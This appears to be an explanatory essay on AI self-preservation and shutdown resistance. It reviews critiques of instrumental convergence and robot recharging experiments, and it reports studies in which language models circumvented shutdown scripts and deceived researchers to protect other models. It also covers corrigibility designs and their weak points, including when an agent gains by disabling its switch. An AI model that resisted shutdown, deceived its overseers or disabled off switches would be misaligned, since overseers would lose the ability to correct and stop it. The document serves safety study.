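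Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the counting. If the single off state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can never leave, most shuffles would favour entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all of these states about equally, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. The hallway example has the same weakness. If we split the off state into ten, each with a different colour of standby light, switching off becomes best in ten cases out of twelve.

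In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes a perfectly rational agent with random desires and finds no general bias towards survival. In a single choice between two options, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. In a series of choices, they favour options that lead to more choices, but these aren't always the safe ones. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. An agent that sticks to its plans would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

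Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the weaker claim that power helps with most goals, but that without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which no recharging robot has.

The critics are right that results about most possible goals do not show what a particular trained agent will do, but much of Omohundro's simpler point still holds. If stopping would lower an agent's score and the agent can tell, it has a reason to keep going, although other goals may outweigh it. When a robot's score is known, an engineer can check directly whether stopping lowers it, without counting possible goals.

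### Five conditions from the robots

The robot experiments suggest that an agent learns to keep itself running when five conditions hold:

1. Its continued operation affects its score.
2. Its horizon reaches past the point where it would otherwise stop.
3. It can sense the threat.
4. It has an action that helps.
5. Training lets it discover that action.

The Khepera met all five where its battery was concerned, since recharging could nearly triple its score. Other agents lacked at least one.

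Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents provide the best evidence about the effect of the score. An agent rewarded only for its own balance gained nothing from a longer run and didn't learn to share. Agents with linked drives learned to share, so sharing was possible and could be learned through training.

The evidence about the horizon comes from Wawerla and Vaughan, who calculated when steep discounting makes recharging pointless but didn't train a robot to find the best policy.

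In a predictable place, an agent can survive by habit without sensing the threat, as Seth's low-noise robots did by following a fixed route. But it has to sense a threat to respond to it.

An agent can also keep a drive after the helpful action stops working, as the Khepera did when Floreano turned off the charging. The conditions describe how an agent acquires a drive, and a learned habit may continue after those conditions no longer hold.

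Whether an agent comes to preserve itself also depends on whether it discovers how. Obstacles kept the Khepera from learning to recharge regularly, even though charging was worth as much as before. No one seems to have varied all five conditions on one robot, so the list is an interpretation of cases that also differ in other ways.

The language-model results fit these conditions less well. GPT-4o attacked its starving neighbour even though it received no score for energy. The conditions describe learning by trial and error, but imitating human writing can produce similar behaviour without them.

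A study from April 2026 fits even worse with the idea that agents preserve themselves because they must stay on to score. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes how researchers in California gave seven language models tasks that would shut down another AI model. In one task, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Models defied such instructions in order to protect the other model, and *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they used deception. Their own operation wasn't at stake, so the need to stay on doesn't explain their behavior. They may have treated deleting a model as harming a colleague, as a character in a story might.

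Tests with unfinished tasks are closer to Omohundro's argument. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. They hadn't needed practice at avoiding this particular shutdown, because they could read the warning and work out what to do. For agents like these, the condition about discovery has to include foresight as well as trial and error.

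The models seem to have been trying to finish the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more under that threat.

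### Why recharging need not lead to resisting shutdown

A robot stops when its battery runs out or when someone switches it off, but the two can affect its score differently. Suppose a robot vacuum has an eight-hour working day and earns a point for each minute of cleaning. Its battery lasts two hours, and if it recharges when necessary, it cleans for five-sixths of the time. A person switches it off after six hours.

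| How the trainers calculate the score | Never recharges | Recharges, accepts shutdown | Recharges, dodges shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points for the day | 120 | 300 | 400 |
| Points per minute until a person switches it off or the day ends | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Recharging more than doubles the score under both rules, but avoiding the off button raises it only under the first. The second rule still penalises the robot for standing idle with a flat battery, but doesn't count the time after someone switches it off. The first column assumes that the person presses the button after six hours even if the battery is already flat.

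A learned agent can also have an incentive to shut itself down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for learning agents, explains that if shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent can gain by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive, or by causing it when that reward is negative. The agent has neither incentive only if it expects a future reward of exactly zero.

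Even when shutdown lowers an agent's score, the agent will learn to avoid it only if it has experienced shutdown in training or can foresee it. The Khepera could neither sense the end of its 150 steps approaching nor delay it. A robot vacuum that nobody switched off in training would have no experience of the off button, but a planner that knows what the button does could predict the consequences before anyone presses it.

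### Taking recharging away from the learner

Engineers can stop a robot from learning to recharge by giving the job to a fixed routine outside the learner, such as a rule that starts charging when the battery falls below a set level. The battery then never runs flat in training, so the learner gets no extra reward for keeping it charged.

The drawback is that the routine may interrupt a job at a bad moment, and the learner can't find a better time to charge. If time at the dock earns no points, the learner may also discover ways to postpone the trip, such as driving slowly to save power or, if it can, interfering with the battery reading. Being switched off still lowers the score if lost time counts, and the routine doesn't change that. *FAITH* similarly uses a separate filter to keep safety out of the task reward, but its 2026 test didn't include an off switch.

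Another approach is to shorten the agent's horizon. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and expects a person to switch it off in 50 steps. It can disable the switch, but doing so takes one step of work. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, all the work it could do after step 50 is worth only about 0.05 points now, less than the point it would lose by disabling the switch. With a factor of 0.99, that later work is worth about 60 points, so the robot gains by disabling the switch.

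Heavy discounting makes the robot worse at any job whose results come late, and it can make recharging pointless. It also fails to stop the robot from resisting an immediate shutdown, because it discourages advance preparation much more than last-second escape. If the person is already reaching for the switch and the robot can escape by giving up two steps of work, escaping is worth 8.1 points even at a discount factor of 0.9, while letting the person press the switch is worth nothing.

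### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed changing how an agent learns from interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains their definition. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions in training don't stop it from learning a policy that would earn the most reward without further interruptions.

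Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by taking a short corridor and 7 by taking a long one. Half the time, people stop it in the short corridor and send it back with nothing. A learning method called Sarsa calculates the value of a choice from what the robot actually does next, including what people make it do. This gives the short corridor a value of 5 points, so the robot learns to take the long one and avoid being stopped. Another method, Q-learning, calculates the value as if the robot will take the best available action next. The short corridor is still worth 10 points under this method, so the interruptions don't teach the robot to avoid it.

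Because of this indifference, the Q-learning robot averages 5 points per trip when it could average 7. The method also needs enough uninterrupted trips for the robot to learn the short corridor's value, so people can interrupt more reliably as training goes on, but not every time from the start.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tests for the problem by giving the agent a button that disables the interruption, which a safely interruptible agent has no reason to use. The test's simple scoring can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. The guarantee also depends on the learning method. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, aren't safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Q-learning's safe interruptibility therefore doesn't extend to the models that got around Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown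 script.

### Making shutdown cost nothing

*Utility indifference*, also Armstrong's idea, changes the score instead. If a robot expects to earn 50 more points by continuing and none after shutdown, its designers add 50 points when a person presses the button. The robot then expects the same total either way, so it gains nothing by interfering with the button.

The compensation has to match the robot's expectations exactly. If the robot comes to expect 60 points while the compensation stays at 50, it gains 10 by avoiding the button, and if it comes to expect only 40, it gains 10 by getting someone to press it. As Thorstad explains, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related result in 2024. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when nobody presses it, and will cause a press if it prefers what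 follows when someone does.

Designers would therefore have to track the robot's own estimate of its future score, which may be hard to read from a neural network. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues argued that an agent should also tend to repair a broken shutdown button. Even an exactly indifferent robot has no reason to do this, because it expects the same score whether or not the button works.

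A newer method trains the agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad describes a 2026 test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. Training rewarded them for choosing each possible run length equally often and for collecting as many coins as they could within that length, and they did both almost perfectly.

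Thorstad objects that the method makes the agent perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 10 in a longer one. If it chooses each half the time, it averages 5.5 coins instead of 10, and the loss grows as the longer run offers more coins. The agent still delays shutdown half the time. The method removes the preference for staying on, but by itself it doesn't make the agent stop when a person wants it to.

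### The off-switch game

Thorstad argues that an agent's wish to continue needn't survive a request to stop, because the agent learns something from the request about what people want. For example, a dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when its owner asks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modeled this idea in the *off-switch game*.

In the game, a robot has a plan but isn't sure whether the person it works for would like the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 points, a bad one −10, and being off 0. A person who makes no mistakes stops only the bad plans.

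| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Let the person decide | Rate of human mistakes above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision is useful information. The designer doesn't have to reward obedience separately, but someone has to be available to judge the plan, and the robot has to wait.

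The incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident. A robot that is 99 per cent confident does better to ignore a person who is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. But people most need to stop a robot when it is confident and mistaken. The game also assumes the robot is trying to do what the person wants. A vacuum scored only on clean floor learns nothing relevant to its score when its owner reaches for the switch.

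Language models can at least take such requests into account, though unevenly. Thorstad reports that when Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to the user's message to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. The models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, and some then interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs. These models are now old, but the results show how much a written safeguard can depend on its wording and placement.

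The robot dog test also had a hardware weakness. Palisade Research set up the button so that the dog shut down only on its next action after a person pressed it, which gave the model a chance to interfere. A switch that directly cut power to the computer and motors would have removed that chance.
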